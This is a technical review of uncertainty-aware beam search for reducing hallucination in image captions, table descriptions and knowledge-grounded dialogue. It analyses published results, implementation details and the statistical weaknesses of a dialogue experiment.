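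The penalty still has no effect on sampling when unlikely tokens are cut off, because it is the same for every token. Top-k sampling keeps the same $k$ tokens because their order is unchanged, and the common factor cancels when the program rescales their probabilities. Nucleus sampling also keeps the same set, provided that the program rescales the probabilities before adding them up. (If it doesn't, the total of 0.34 never reaches a threshold of 0.8 and nothing gets cut, which is a bug.) A temperature setting divides the penalty by a constant, so the penalty is still equal across tokens.

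Wan and colleagues remark that UABS cannot be applied to top-k sampling because Xiao and Wang designed it for beam search. A stronger reason is that the penalty cancels. A programmer can add it to a sampler, but each token will still have the same probability of being drawn.

The restriction matters most for dialogue. Wang and colleagues consider beam search less suitable for dialogue than for translation or summarisation because the right reply length varies so much. Uncertainty could affect a sampler only by changing the shape of the distribution, for instance by lowering the temperature at uncertain prefixes. But a lower temperature would make the most probable token, such as "bed" after "a cat on a", even more probable.

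The penalty cancels because probabilities are rescaled at every step, not because sampling is random. In principle, a program could draw whole texts with probability proportional to $p(y \mid x)\,e^{-\lambda u(y \mid x)}$. The penalty would then affect which texts are drawn, because different texts accumulate different amounts of uncertainty. Doing this exactly would require summing over every possible text, so practical methods compare a small number of candidates.

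### Variants of beam search

The uncertainty penalty helps only if the beam holds at least two prefixes that differ in uncertainty. Two prefixes that differ only in their last token have the same penalty. Diverse beam search should therefore suit UABS better than ordinary beam search, because it divides the beam into groups and penalizes candidates for being too similar. Hugging Face's example uses six beams in three groups. For a given number of beams, diverse beam search needs no additional predictions from the model, but it brings less probable prefixes into the beam and adds a second penalty weight to tune.

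Transformers can also combine beam search with sampling. If the program pools the extensions of all the prefixes and samples from the pool, the uncertainty penalty makes extensions of uncertain prefixes less likely to be chosen. If it samples separately for each prefix, the penalty cancels as before.

Even without an uncertainty penalty, beam search often produces text with lower entropy than greedy decoding does. Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025), in *Decoding Uncertainty*, measured the average token entropy of text from three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For two of the models, beam search gave lower entropy than greedy decoding on all four tasks (trivia questions, news summaries, translation and code). On trivia questions, entropy fell from 0.80 to 0.52 for one model and from 0.44 to 0.30 for the other. For the third, Llama 2, entropy fell on three tasks but rose on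 news summaries, from 0.16 to as much as 0.32. A penalty on total uncertainty may have less effect where beam search has already lowered the entropy.

### Looking one step ahead

A program can give each token $v$ its own penalty by appending $v$ to the prefix and running the model once more. It then uses the uncertainty of the resulting prediction, $u(c, v)$, in place of $u(c)$. Because $u(c, v)$ differs from token to token, it can also affect greedy decoding and sampling.

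In the cat example, greedy decoding chooses between "a", which has a log-probability of −0.69 and a following entropy of 1.08, and "the", which has −0.92 and 0.33. Once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.3, it picks "the", which leads to "rug" with probability 0.90. In top-2 sampling, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 increases the chance of drawing "the" from 0.44 to 0.63. In beam search, looking ahead also removes the one-step delay, so the penalty can take effect in time to keep a promising prefix in the beam.

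The penalty still doesn't measure whether the token is right. The entropy after "a cat on a bed" measures the model's uncertainty about what follows "bed". The penalty therefore favors tokens that begin a stock phrase, since the next token is easy to predict. For example, if "of" is certain after "a cat on top", the entropy there is zero. At $\lambda = 5$, "top" then scores −2.30 and "the" scores −2.54, so greedy decoding starts the phrase "on top of", even though "top" had a probability of only 0.10. The end marker also has a look-ahead penalty of zero, because no prediction follows it, and this adds to the bias toward short texts.

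Looking ahead from every token in a vocabulary of 30,000 would take 30,000 extra predictions for each prefix and model, so a practical version would try only the few most probable tokens. *Improved Beam Search for Hallucination Mitigation in Abstractive Summarization* (2022) describes a longer look-ahead that uses entailment instead of uncertainty. It completes each candidate summary greedily, checks the completed text against the source with an entailment classifier, and adjusts the candidate's probability based on the result. This takes more computation than looking one token ahead, but unlike entropy, the entailment score depends on how the candidate's content compares with the source.

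### Rescoring finished texts

A simpler option is to draw several complete responses with any sampling method, score each one with $\log p(y \mid x) - \lambda\,u(y \mid x)$, and keep the one with the highest score. The responses usually contain different prefixes, so their penalties can differ. Minimum Bayes risk decoding and ranking by sequence-level certainty also choose among complete responses, but they use other scores.

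Rescoring cannot steer a response while the model is writing it, so if all the samples contain a hallucination, the program has to return one of them. The samples also need to differ. After "a cat on the", there is a 0.59 probability that five independent draws all give "rug", which leaves no alternatives for the penalty to rank. Beam search avoids such duplicates, so *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (2025) uses it to collect distinct candidates and weights each by its share of their combined probability. It does this to estimate a model's uncertainty, but the same candidates could be rescored. Rescoring also needs one of the length corrections from translation, because finished responses vary in length much more than prefixes at the same step of a beam.

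Rescoring takes comparatively little compute because a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, can process all the positions of a finished text in one run. One of the five models can write the samples, and the other four can score them afterwards, so the models no longer have to run together at every token or fit in memory at the same time. The table gives approximate counts for a 20-token output, with five models and either five beams or five samples.

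| Method | Model runs |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding with one model | 20 |
| UABS | 500 |
| UABS with look-ahead over ten tokens per prefix | 5,000 |
| Rescoring five samples written by one model | 120 |

(Each run processes one text with one model. The 120 runs are 100 to write the samples and 20 to score them with the other four models. The scoring runs process more tokens each, but do so in parallel.)

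UABS also can't use speculative decoding in Hugging Face's Transformers library. In this common way to save time, a small model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. According to Hugging Face, the library supports it only for greedy decoding and sampling, the two methods in which the penalty cancels out.

### Software and access to the model

Calculating entropy requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary, but many interfaces return only the top few. vLLM, an open-source program for running language models on a server, can return the log-probabilities of the whole vocabulary through a setting described in its *sampling params*. According to an automated answer in the forum thread *How to obtain the logprob of a specified token in a step?*, the default limit is 20 log-probabilities per position, and raising it slows generation considerably.

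Twenty tokens may not be enough to estimate the entropy accurately. If they cover 95% of the probability in a vocabulary of 100,000, the missing 5% adds at least 0.15 to the entropy (if it belongs to a single token) and at most 0.73 (if it is spread evenly over the rest). Epistemic uncertainty is often a small difference between two entropies, so an error of this size could easily exceed it.

The program must also let the user change how the beam ranks candidates. vLLM's *Generative Models* demonstrates a beam search function with five beams, but the function has no setting for an uncertainty penalty. vLLM's *beam search* scores a candidate by dividing its total log-probability by its length raised to an adjustable power, which is 1 by default. To run UABS, a user would have to edit this code to subtract the penalty and collect the full distributions at every step. With the default power,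 subtracting the penalty before the division gives the length-normalised version of UABS.

Transformers is easier to adapt because it has beam search built in and can load a custom generation method from a model's repository, as Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* explains. A programmer could write UABS as one of these methods or apply the penalty in a logits processor, a function that modifies the scores of the next tokens at each step. With a logits processor, the program has to subtract the penalty after it converts the raw scores into probabilities and before it adds the result to the prefix's total. If it subtracts earlier, the conversion cancels the penalty, just as in sampling.

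For the epistemic version, LM-Polygraph's `lm_polygraph.utils.ensemble_utils.ensemble_beam` module contains much of what UABS needs. It extends the beam search in Transformers to average several models, and its output can include each model's scores and uncertainty values. The search function has no parameter for a penalty weight, so a user would have to add code to subtract the penalty. The models also need a common vocabulary, because token-by-token averaging makes sense only if they all divide text into the same tokens.

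Rescoring needs no change to the search. A user can submit a finished response as part of the input and request the model's predictions at each position. vLLM can return log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every input token, and the serving software described in NVIDIA's *Additional Outputs* can return the raw scores. A program can calculate the entropy from either.

Commercial services are more restrictive. According to vLLM's documentation, OpenAI's text completion interface does not support beam search. A user could in principle rebuild the search by requesting one token at a time for each prefix, if the service returned enough probabilities and could continue a partly written reply. That might allow a rough penalty on total uncertainty. An epistemic penalty would also require several separately trained versions of the same model, so it would not work with a service that offers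 only one.

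## Results on image captions and table descriptions

Xiao and Wang trained their own models, so they had the full distributions and could change the search. They first tested the assumption behind the penalty, that hallucination becomes more likely as uncertainty rises. Then they measured the penalty's effect on captions and table descriptions.

### Uncertain words in captions

The captioning experiments used four models that process the image differently. FC receives one summary of the image at the start of the sentence. Att2In can focus on different parts of the image at each word, and BUTD does the same with objects and other salient regions. The fourth model is a transformer.

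Xiao and Wang measured the entropy of the prediction for every object word in the test captions and used CHAIR to check whether the object was hallucinated. In all four models, the share of hallucinated objects rose with entropy. The transformer had the highest hallucination rate among high-entropy predictions but the lowest overall, presumably because it made few such predictions.

CHAIR does not cover actions, so the researchers labelled them by hand. They picked out verbs such as "holding" and "eating", took 400 examples from each model, and judged whether each verb fit the photograph. The table gives the share of verbs that did not fit.

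| Entropy at the verb | FC | Att2In | BUTD | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3.0% |
| 0.8 to 1.6 | 0% | 0% | 2.9% | 5.5% |
| 1.6 to 2.4 | 2.3% | 3.4% | 1.9% | 6.6% |
| 2.4 to 3.2 | 12.9% | 6.6% | 12.8% | 8.8% |
| 3.2 to 4.0 | 15.7% | 12.1% | 17.2% | 12.0% |
| above 4.0 | 31.0% | 22.0% | 25.5% | 43.8% |

The trend is clear, but the top band seems to contain few verbs. FC's figure of 31.03% corresponds to 9 verbs out of 29, or a multiple of both numbers. If there were 29 verbs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 49%. Even in this band, most of each model's verbs were suitable.

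A few hand-picked examples suggest that the uncertainty comes from odd-looking objects that are hard to recognise. BUTD had an entropy of 5.29 at "cake" for a photograph in which candles in the background look like cakes, but only 0.09 for the cake in a wedding photograph. It also had an entropy of 4.80 at "motorcycle" for a real motorcycle covered in vines. A penalty on uncertainty counts against the word for such an object whether or not the word is correct.

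Xiao and Wang also used their ensembles to compare epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty correlated more strongly with hallucination in all four models, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.36, against 0.13 to 0.30 for aleatoric uncertainty. The difference was tiny for FC (0.313 against 0.299), but for the transformer the epistemic correlation was about twice as high (0.269 against 0.131).

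These correlations are weak, as Xiao and Wang say, but the scale is a little misleading because hallucination is a rare yes-or-no outcome, which limits how high the correlation can go. If 5.5% of objects are invented and the uncertainty scores follow a bell curve, even a score that ranks every invented object above every real one has a correlation of only about 0.49.

### Uncertain table descriptions

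For tables, Xiao and Wang looked at whole sentences, averaging the entropy over each description their model wrote for the ToTTo validation set. They compared the 5% of descriptions with the highest averages, the 5% with the lowest, and 5% from the middle. The set has 7,700 tables, so each group has about 385 descriptions. They used BLEU to measure how much of the wording matches a human reference, on a scale from 0 to 100, and human judges assessed qualities that BLEU does not measure.

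| Average entropy | BLEU | Fluent | Faithful | Covers less than the reference | Covers more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 to 0.27 | 72.8 | 100% | 99.0% | 22.2% | 7.7% |
| 0.83 to 0.89 | 31.5 | 87.3% | 78.9% | 35.2% | 16.9% |
| 1.83 to 3.74 | 10.2 | 46.0% | 41.3% | 79.4% | 4.7% |

The fall in faithfulness from 99% to 41% comes from comparing the least uncertain descriptions with the most uncertain ones. More than half of the most uncertain descriptions were not even fluent, so high entropy here is a sign of general failure as much as of hallucination. The two groups also describe different tables. The low-entropy group's BLEU score of 72.8 means that the model's wording was very close to the reference, which suggests that the tables in that group were easy.

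The middle group was the most likely to cover more than the reference. Xiao and Wang attribute this to human writers including some facts only sometimes, which makes the model less certain about those facts than about the ones writers nearly always mention. The optional facts may be faithful, but an uncertainty penalty discourages them too.

### The penalty's effect on captions

Xiao and Wang expected UABS to reduce hallucinations but also lower caption quality somewhat, and it did both with all four models. As the penalty weight rose, $\text{CHAIR}_i$ fell, but so did CIDEr, which measures similarity to human captions and gives more credit for informative words. Penalizing epistemic uncertainty gave the best combinations of the two scores.

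For BUTD, they also counted the objects. The table adds estimates of how many were invented and how many were correct, calculated by multiplying the number of objects by the hallucination rate. This treats the rate as a share of the objects mentioned, as in $\text{CHAIR}_i$.

| Penalty and weight | Objects named | Hallucination rate | Invented | Correct | Generic captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
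| none | 7,328 | 5.5% | 403 | 6,925 | 0% |
| epistemic, 10 | 7,195 | 5.2% | 374 | 6,821 | 0% |
| epistemic, 20 | 7,078 | 4.9% | 347 | 6,731 | 0.2% |
| epistemic, 40 | 6,912 | 4.2% | 290 | 6,622 | 1.5% |
| epistemic, 80 | 6,493 | 3.6% | 234 | 6,259 | 4.6% |
| aleatoric, 0.4 | 7,051 | 5.1% | 360 | 6,691 | 0% |
| aleatoric, 1.0 | 6,800 | 4.7% | 320 | 6,480 | 1.0% |
| aleatoric, 4.0 | 4,349 | 4.1% | 178 | 4,171 | 28.4% |

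The heaviest epistemic penalty removed about 170 invented objects and about 670 correct ones, or roughly four correct objects for each invented one. These are net changes, since a new caption can also add objects.

The penalty removed 42% of the objects BUTD invented and 10% of those it named correctly. BUTD had named 17 correct objects for every invented one, so the penalty removed about four correct objects for each invented one, whereas deleting objects at random would have removed 17. The share of invented objects fell by 1.9 percentage points, which is too large a drop to be explained by sampling error. If we treat the objects as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about 1.2 to 2.6 points.

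Whether it is worth omitting some objects to avoid inventing others depends on how the captions are used. People captioning the same photographs named 6,114 objects, fewer than BUTD did even under the heaviest epistemic penalty, so some of the omitted objects may be background details that people leave out anyway. For someone who can't see the photograph, an invented object could easily be worse than four omissions.

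The epistemic penalty lost more correct objects for each invented one it removed as its weight increased. The ratio was 2.7 between no penalty and a weight of 40, and about 6.5 between 40 and 80. The aleatoric penalty was worse at every comparable setting. At a weight of 1.0, for example, it removed 83 invented objects and lost 445 correct ones, whereas the epistemic penalty at 40 removed 113 and lost 303.

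The heaviest aleatoric penalty also made 28.4% of the captions generic. A typical one was "there is no image here to provide a caption for", which the model presumably learned from annotators whose photographs had failed to load. After the first few words, each next word is easy to predict, so the sentence has little total uncertainty. It is false for every photograph in the test, but CHAIR doesn't count it as a hallucination because it names no objects.

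Generic captions also account for part of the epistemic result. At a weight of 80, 4.6% of the captions for the 5,000 test photographs were generic, or 230 captions. BUTD normally named about 1.5 objects per caption, so these captions account for around 340 of the 835 objects that disappeared. A weight of 40 looks like a better choice, since it removed two thirds as many invented objects while producing a third as many generic captions.

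The uncertainty penalty had uneven effects in two of Xiao and Wang's examples. Without it, the first caption described a vase of flowers on a table that was not in the image. At a penalty weight of 20, the caption no longer mentioned the table and correctly added that the flowers were white. At 80, it mentioned only a vase with flowers in it. The second caption, about a wooden cutting board "topped with lots of food", did not change at 20. At 80, it became "a cutting board that has a bunch on it", which is less informative and barely makes sense.

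Other interventions can also lower CHAIR by making captions mention fewer objects. In *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy*, Song, Luo and colleagues (2026) adjusted how the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B distributes its attention over a photograph. At their chosen strength, $\text{CHAIR}_i$ fell from 13.6% to 5.9%, and the share of real objects that the captions mentioned fell from 78.1% to 68.2%. Slightly stronger settings lowered $\text{CHAIR}_i$ to 2.0% and then 1.8%, but the captions then mentioned only 37.8% and 8.9% of the real objects. Song and colleagues warn that an intervention this strong lowers CHAIR artificially.

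### The penalty's effect on table descriptions

On ToTTo, Xiao and Wang tested only epistemic penalties. Human judges assessed 100 randomly chosen descriptions at each weight.

| Epistemic weight | BLEU | Fluent | Faithful | Covers less than the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.1 | 92% | 79% | 34% |
| 10 | 33.6 | 83% | 84% | 41% |
| 20 | 27.4 | 73% | 80% | 52% |

Xiao and Wang interpret this as a gain in faithfulness from a relatively small penalty. With 100 descriptions per weight, though, the gain from 79% to 84% could easily be chance. The standard error of the difference between two independent samples is

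$$\sqrt{\frac{0.79 \times 0.21}{100} + \frac{0.84 \times 0.16}{100}} \approx 0.055,$$

or 5.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 16. If the true gain were 5 points, it would take around 940 descriptions at each weight to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Using the same 100 tables at both weights could have made the comparison more precise, but not precise enough. At best, the penalty would have corrected five unfaithful descriptions and made no faithful ones unfaithful. An exact test that treats changes in either direction as equally likely gives this result a two-sided p-value of 0.06.

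In the ToTTo experiment, fluency fell by 19 points when the penalty weight rose from 0 to 20, a drop of more than three times its standard error. The share of descriptions covering less than the reference rose by 18 points, or about 2.6 standard errors. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that a heavy penalty damages the text, but only weak evidence that a lighter one makes it more faithful.

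Xiao and Wang observe that larger penalties drop statements the model is less confident about, whether or not they are correct. In the description of Janet Gaynor's Academy Award, a penalty weight of 10 removed the nonsensical film title but did not replace it with *7th Heaven*. In a sentence about an Olympic competitor named Barrows, a weight of 20 removed the Virgin Islands and the 2008 Summer Olympics, which were both correct, and kept the score of 164.

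### Why a real correlation can give a weak method

Words the model is uncertain about are more likely to be wrong, but most are still right. In the highest-entropy band for FC, 31% of the verbs were unsuitable. Filtering out every verb in that band would therefore remove more than two suitable verbs for each unsuitable one, and would still miss the unsuitable verbs at lower entropy.

Another reason is that the correlations pool words from different photographs, whereas UABS chooses among captions for the same photograph. Suppose that objects in captions of blurred photographs have an entropy of about 4 and 30% of them are invented, while objects in captions of sharp photographs have an entropy of about 1 and 2% are invented. The pooled correlation would be strong because entropy is higher for the difficult photographs. But if the small differences in entropy between captions of the same photograph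 were unrelated to which caption had more invented objects, choosing the less uncertain caption would not reduce the number of invented objects on average.

The ToTTo comparison has the same limitation, since its groups contain different tables. A more relevant test would be to generate several candidates for each source and check whether the less uncertain ones are more faithful. The caption results suggest some such relationship, because the penalty did better than random deletion, but the relationship is probably weaker than the pooled figures imply.

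The search can also weaken the correlation. Xiao and Wang measured it on captions generated by normal decoding, but a heavy penalty favors captions with unusually low uncertainty, which can arise for reasons unrelated to the photograph. The sentence about a missing image is an extreme case. Stock phrases and vague wording are milder cases, and they explain why quality falls fastest at the largest penalty weights.

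The penalty cannot give the model information it lacks. If the model does not recognise an object, the search can leave it out or choose another word, but the correct word may not be among the candidates.

### Uncertainty in newer vision-language models

Since 2021, general-purpose vision-language models have come to write image descriptions of around a hundred tokens, where BUTD wrote nine. Uncertainty is linked to invented objects in these models too. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023) found that invented objects were mostly words to which the model had given a low probability. They also appeared more often late in a description, and among objects that tend to occur together in the training data.

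*First Logit Boosting* (2026) compares LLaVA-1.5's entropy at invented and correct nouns on AMBER, a set of 1,004 images with labelled objects. The average entropy was 3.27 at 589 invented nouns and 1.95 at 2,949 correct ones.

Chen and colleagues ran the most thorough test, scoring objects in descriptions of 5,000 MSCOCO images. They report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen invented object has a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. It is 50% for a useless score and 100% for a perfect one. They compared entropy with a rule that uses only a word's position in the description and treats later objects as more likely to be invented. For six of the models, they repeated the test on Objects365, another set of labelled photographs.

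| Model | Entropy, MSCOCO | Position alone, MSCOCO | Entropy, Objects365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 73.4 | 83.4 | 69.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 73.6 | 83.2 | 69.4 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 82.5 | 88.5 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3VL-8B | 68.5 | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| InternVL2-8B | 65.8 | 77.0 | 58.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 67.3 | 72.2 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8 | 78.3 | not tested |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 69.0 | 76.3 | not tested |

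Entropy beat chance in every case, but only narrowly for three of the six models on Objects365. On MSCOCO, it was less informative than position for all eight models. The newer Qwen and InternVL models did slightly better than their predecessors, so there is no sign that the link is disappearing. However, all of these are small open models, and the largest commercial ones may behave differently.

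Position's success in predicting hallucinations matters for judging UABS. If invented objects tend to come late, any method that ends descriptions early will lower the hallucination rate, even if its uncertainty signal is worthless. Shortening can't explain much of the BUTD result, because those captions became only 2% shorter, but it could matter much more for long descriptions.

Entropy does depend on the image, though. When Chen and colleagues replaced the photograph with a blank grey one and kept the original description, entropy no longer separated invented objects from real ones. In the same test, two detectors based on the model's attention kept nearly all their accuracy with LLaVA-1.5-13B, which suggests they were mostly tracking position. Compared with detectors that use the model's internal state, entropy was weakest on objects the model would have named without seeing the image.

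Entropy's average AUROC across the six main models is about 72, and a filter with that AUROC would remove many real objects along with the invented ones. If the scores of real and invented objects follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches half of the invented objects would also catch about 21% of the real ones. In Chen and colleagues' tests, about 21% of the objects were invented, so the filter would remove 1.5 real objects for each invented one. If only 5.5% were invented, as with BUTD, it would remove seven real objects for each invented one.

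With the heaviest epistemic penalty, UABS removed 42% of the invented objects and 10% of the correct ones. Under the same assumptions, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 78. By this rough estimate, UABS did no worse than a filter using a fairly good uncertainty signal, and the main limit was the quality of the signal.

These tests measure entropy only at object words, but UABS adds up the uncertainty at every token. *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well entropy detects hallucinations across all the tokens in descriptions of 50 MSCOCO images. The AUROC was 38.0, which is below chance, so the hallucinated tokens tended to have lower entropy than the others. The test was small, and only about 1.2% of the tokens counted as hallucinated, but the result is plausible because a model can be uncertain at many points where several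 wordings would be equally good.

The counts in *First Logit Boosting* support the same conclusion. The descriptions had 105,803 tokens with an average entropy of 1.82. The labelled invented nouns contributed only about 1% of the total entropy, calculated by multiplying the averages by the counts. A penalty on the summed entropy of such descriptions would therefore fall almost entirely on other words. An epistemic penalty should do better, since it is meant to ignore harmless choices of wording, but neither study measured disagreement between models.

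*First Logit Boosting* also suggests why low entropy and fewer hallucinations can go together. The average entropy at a noun was 2.00 after "the" and 3.19 after "a". Of the labelled nouns, 5.8% were invented after "the", compared with 22.5% after "a". "The" often refers back to something the description has already mentioned, while "a" usually introduces something new. A description can therefore lower both its entropy and its hallucination rate by saying more about the same objects.

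A long description can include fewer invented objects without losing real content. When the researchers raised only the probability of "The", the rate of invented objects fell from 11.9% to 6.5%, while the share of real objects mentioned rose slightly, from 49.6% to 50.6%. The average entropy at nouns fell by just 4%. A nine-token caption has little room to mention an object again, which may be why UABS had to leave objects out.

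Some researchers measure uncertainty in the image instead of the words. A vision-language model divides a photograph into patches and represents each one as an image token. In *On Epistemic Uncertainty of Visual Tokens for Object Hallucinations*, Seo, Kang and colleagues (2025) measured the uncertainty of these tokens with Monte Carlo dropout in the image-processing part of the model. They grouped the results by uncertainty and found a statistically significant trend across the groups, with more invented objects for images with more uncertain tokens. This establishes the direction of the link, but averaging within groups hides how well the measure works for a single image. When they hid the most uncertain image tokens from later processing, the rate of invented objects fell.

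Fang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Uncertainty to Trust*, also work with image tokens and borrow the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They translate each image token into a distribution over words and call the token epistemically uncertain if this distribution differs greatly from the average for the whole image. Then they generate each word by majority vote across several versions of the image with different uncertain tokens removed. They report fewer invented objects on CHAIR. But their measure needs only one model and picks out distinctive patches, such as one showing the word "Berlin", so this result is little evidence about the disagreement between models that UABS penalizes.

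## The test on knowledge-grounded dialogue

The main evidence against UABS comes from one dialogue experiment, which Wan and colleagues presented at a 2024 workshop on secure and trustworthy language models. They used UABS as a baseline for their own method, which ranks finished responses, and found that UABS made no clear difference to faithfulness. They concluded that "controlling token-level uncertainty cannot effectively reduce hallucination" in this task. That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence, mainly because their penalty was so light that it could hardly have changed the results.

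### The conversations

Wan and colleagues trained their models on FaithDial, a set of 5,649 conversations. Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (*FAITHDIAL*, 2022) made it by correcting an older dataset, Wizard of Wikipedia. In that dataset, one person asks about a topic and another answers using a short Wikipedia passage. The people answering often ignored the passage, and only 20.9% of their responses were faithful to it. In one conversation, someone who is afraid of sharks asks whether the other person surfs. The passage only defines surfing, but the other person replies by describing their love of it.

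Paid annotators rewrote this reply so that the speaker admits to being a bot and then explains what a surfer does. They edited 84.7% of the responses in the dataset. In a check of 500 edited responses, 94.4% were faithful.

After training, the model receives the passage and the last turn of the conversation, and writes a response. Wan and colleagues tested UABS on GPT2-small, a 2019 language model with 117 million parameters. They used a beam width of 5 and limited each response to 100 new tokens. The human responses in FaithDial's test set average about 21 tokens, twice the length of a human image caption.

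They also used two other test sets, without further training. In CMU-DoG, people discuss films using Wikipedia articles. In TopicalChat, they discuss many subjects using facts from Wikipedia, Reddit and news articles. Both sets are a poor match for a model trained to stick to its source. Dziri and colleagues cite an audit in which only 16.2% of the human responses in CMU-DoG and 22.9% in TopicalChat were faithful. A model in these conversations often has to respond to an opinion or a personal remark that the source does not cover.

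### The classifier

Wan and colleagues measured faithfulness with FaithCritic, a classifier that decides whether a passage supports a response. Dziri and colleagues trained it on about 14,000 hallucinated responses and 20,000 faithful ones. It was 86.5% accurate on test examples of the same kind, but only 71.6% on BEGIN, another set of labelled dialogue responses.

Dziri and colleagues also had people judge 200 responses from each of several models. The table compares the two measures for T5, another language model, after training on FaithDial.

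| Test set | Unfaithful, by FaithCritic | Hallucinated, by human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | 4.3% | 23.2% |
| CMU-DoG | 21.8% | 48.4% |
| TopicalChat | 59.3% | 41.0% |

The classifier found far fewer problems than people did on FaithDial and CMU-DoG, and more on TopicalChat. The FaithDial figure is probably low partly because most of the classifier's faithful examples were responses edited for FaithDial. A model trained on FaithDial learns to write in the same style, so the classifier may partly be detecting that style.

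Large differences show up in both measures. When Dziri and colleagues trained T5 on FaithDial instead of Wizard of Wikipedia, the share of responses that FaithCritic classified as unfaithful fell from 46.5% to 4.3%, and the share that people judged to be hallucinated fell from 55.8% to 23.2%. Small differences are less dependable, because classification errors shrink them. If the classifier is right 86.5% of the time for faithful and unfaithful responses alike, a true gain of 5 percentage points appears as about 3.7, and if it is right 71.6% of the time, as about 2.2.

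### The results with beam search

The table gives the share of GPT2-small's responses that FaithCritic classified as faithful. The last two rows are versions of Wan and colleagues' own method, which generates five candidates and keeps either the one with the highest average token log-probability or the one that agrees most with the other four.

| Method | FaithDial | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
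| Ordinary beam search | 66.0% | 43.2% | 12.1% |
| UABS | 65.0% | 43.7% | 13.2% |
| Beam search, ranked by probability | 73.9% | 42.9% | 11.6% |
| Beam search, ranked by agreement | 71.6% | 44.8% | 13.2% |

UABS did slightly worse than ordinary beam search on FaithDial and slightly better on the other two sets. Wan and colleagues give no significance test for these differences.

The difference on FaithDial is small enough to be chance. Dziri and colleagues count 7,101 turns in the test set, but these include the turns of the person asking. The dataset's entry on Hugging Face lists 3,539 test responses, so a drop of 1.0 point is about 35 responses. If we treat the two runs as independent, the standard error of the difference is

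$$\sqrt{\frac{0.66 \times 0.34}{3539} + \frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{3539}} \approx 0.011,$$

or 1.1 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 1.2. At this setting, then, UABS probably did not raise GPT2-small's score on FaithDial by much more than a point.

Both methods answered the same prompts, so comparing them prompt by prompt would be more precise and might even show that UABS did slight harm. If $n$ is the number of prompts for which the classifier labeled the two methods' responses differently, a net loss of 35 is statistically significant when $35/\sqrt{n}$ exceeds 1.96, which happens when $n$ is below about 320. Wan and colleagues do not report $n$.

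The gains on the other sets are weak evidence too. If the runs were independent, the 1.1-point gain on TopicalChat would be significant only with at least 7,000 responses, and the 0.5-point gain on CMU-DoG only with about 75,000.

On two of the three datasets, Wan and colleagues' own ranking by probability also fails the standard they apply to UABS. With beam search, it scored below both UABS and ordinary beam search on CMU-DoG and TopicalChat. Their ranking by agreement improved on ordinary beam search on all three datasets, but on TopicalChat it only tied with UABS.

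On FaithDial, both rankings clearly beat UABS. This doesn't show that token-level scoring is the problem, because the ranking by probability also uses token-level scores. That ranking averages the tokens' log-probabilities, which corrects for length, while UABS adds them up and subtracts a penalty. The ranking also chooses among finished responses, while UABS chooses during generation. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

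### The weight of the penalty

Wan and colleagues set the penalty weight for epistemic uncertainty to 0.2 and write that they followed Xiao and Wang's implementation. But the smallest epistemic weight in the published caption experiments was 10, which is 50 times as large. A weight of 0.2 usually changes the choice only between candidates that are almost equally probable.

The caption results suggest roughly how large an effect to expect. An epistemic weight of 10 lowered BUTD's hallucination rate from 5.5% to 5.2%, a relative drop of about 5%. On FaithDial, where 34% of GPT2-small's responses were unfaithful with ordinary beam search, the same relative drop would raise the faithful share by about 1.9 percentage points. A test of this size could easily miss an increase that small. If the effect shrinks in proportion to the weight, a weight of 0.2 would raise the faithful share by 0.04 points,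 or about one response in the test set.

Dialogue may respond to the penalty differently from captions, and the effect may not be proportional to the weight. But the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of about 80 for the experiment to have a good chance of detecting a benefit.

### What the code penalized

It is also unclear which kind of uncertainty the experiment measured. Wan and colleagues describe their code as a modified implementation of UABS for dialogue and do not mention an ensemble.

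With a single model, the average of the predictions is that model's prediction. Total and aleatoric uncertainty are equal, and epistemic uncertainty is zero at every token, so UABS would return the same text as ordinary beam search at any penalty weight. The two methods had different scores on all three test sets, so the code must have done something else.

The test may have used several models, or several runs of one model with dropout, that the paper doesn't mention. If so, the right baseline would use the same averaged predictions with $\lambda = 0$, but the paper describes its baseline only as beam search.

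It is also possible that the code penalized the ordinary entropy of one model and the paper calls this epistemic uncertainty. A weight of 0.2 would then be near the bottom of Xiao and Wang's range for aleatoric and total uncertainty. In their caption test, an aleatoric weight of 0.1 lowered BUTD's hallucination rate from 5.5% to 5.4%, and a weight of 0.4 lowered it to 5.1%. A weight of 0.2 might therefore give a relative drop of about 4%. A similar drop on FaithDial would be a gain of 1.2 points, again too small for this test to detect reliably.

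Under either reading, a result near zero is what one would expect even if a properly weighted penalty worked.

### An odd baseline

Wan and colleagues wrote their own beam search, and its results on FaithDial are surprising. GPT2-small's responses were 66.0% faithful with beam search but 91.2% faithful with nucleus sampling. The beam search figure is harder to explain than the sampling figure, which is plausible because Dziri and colleagues found that 94.2% of a similarly trained GPT2 model's responses were faithful with nucleus sampling.

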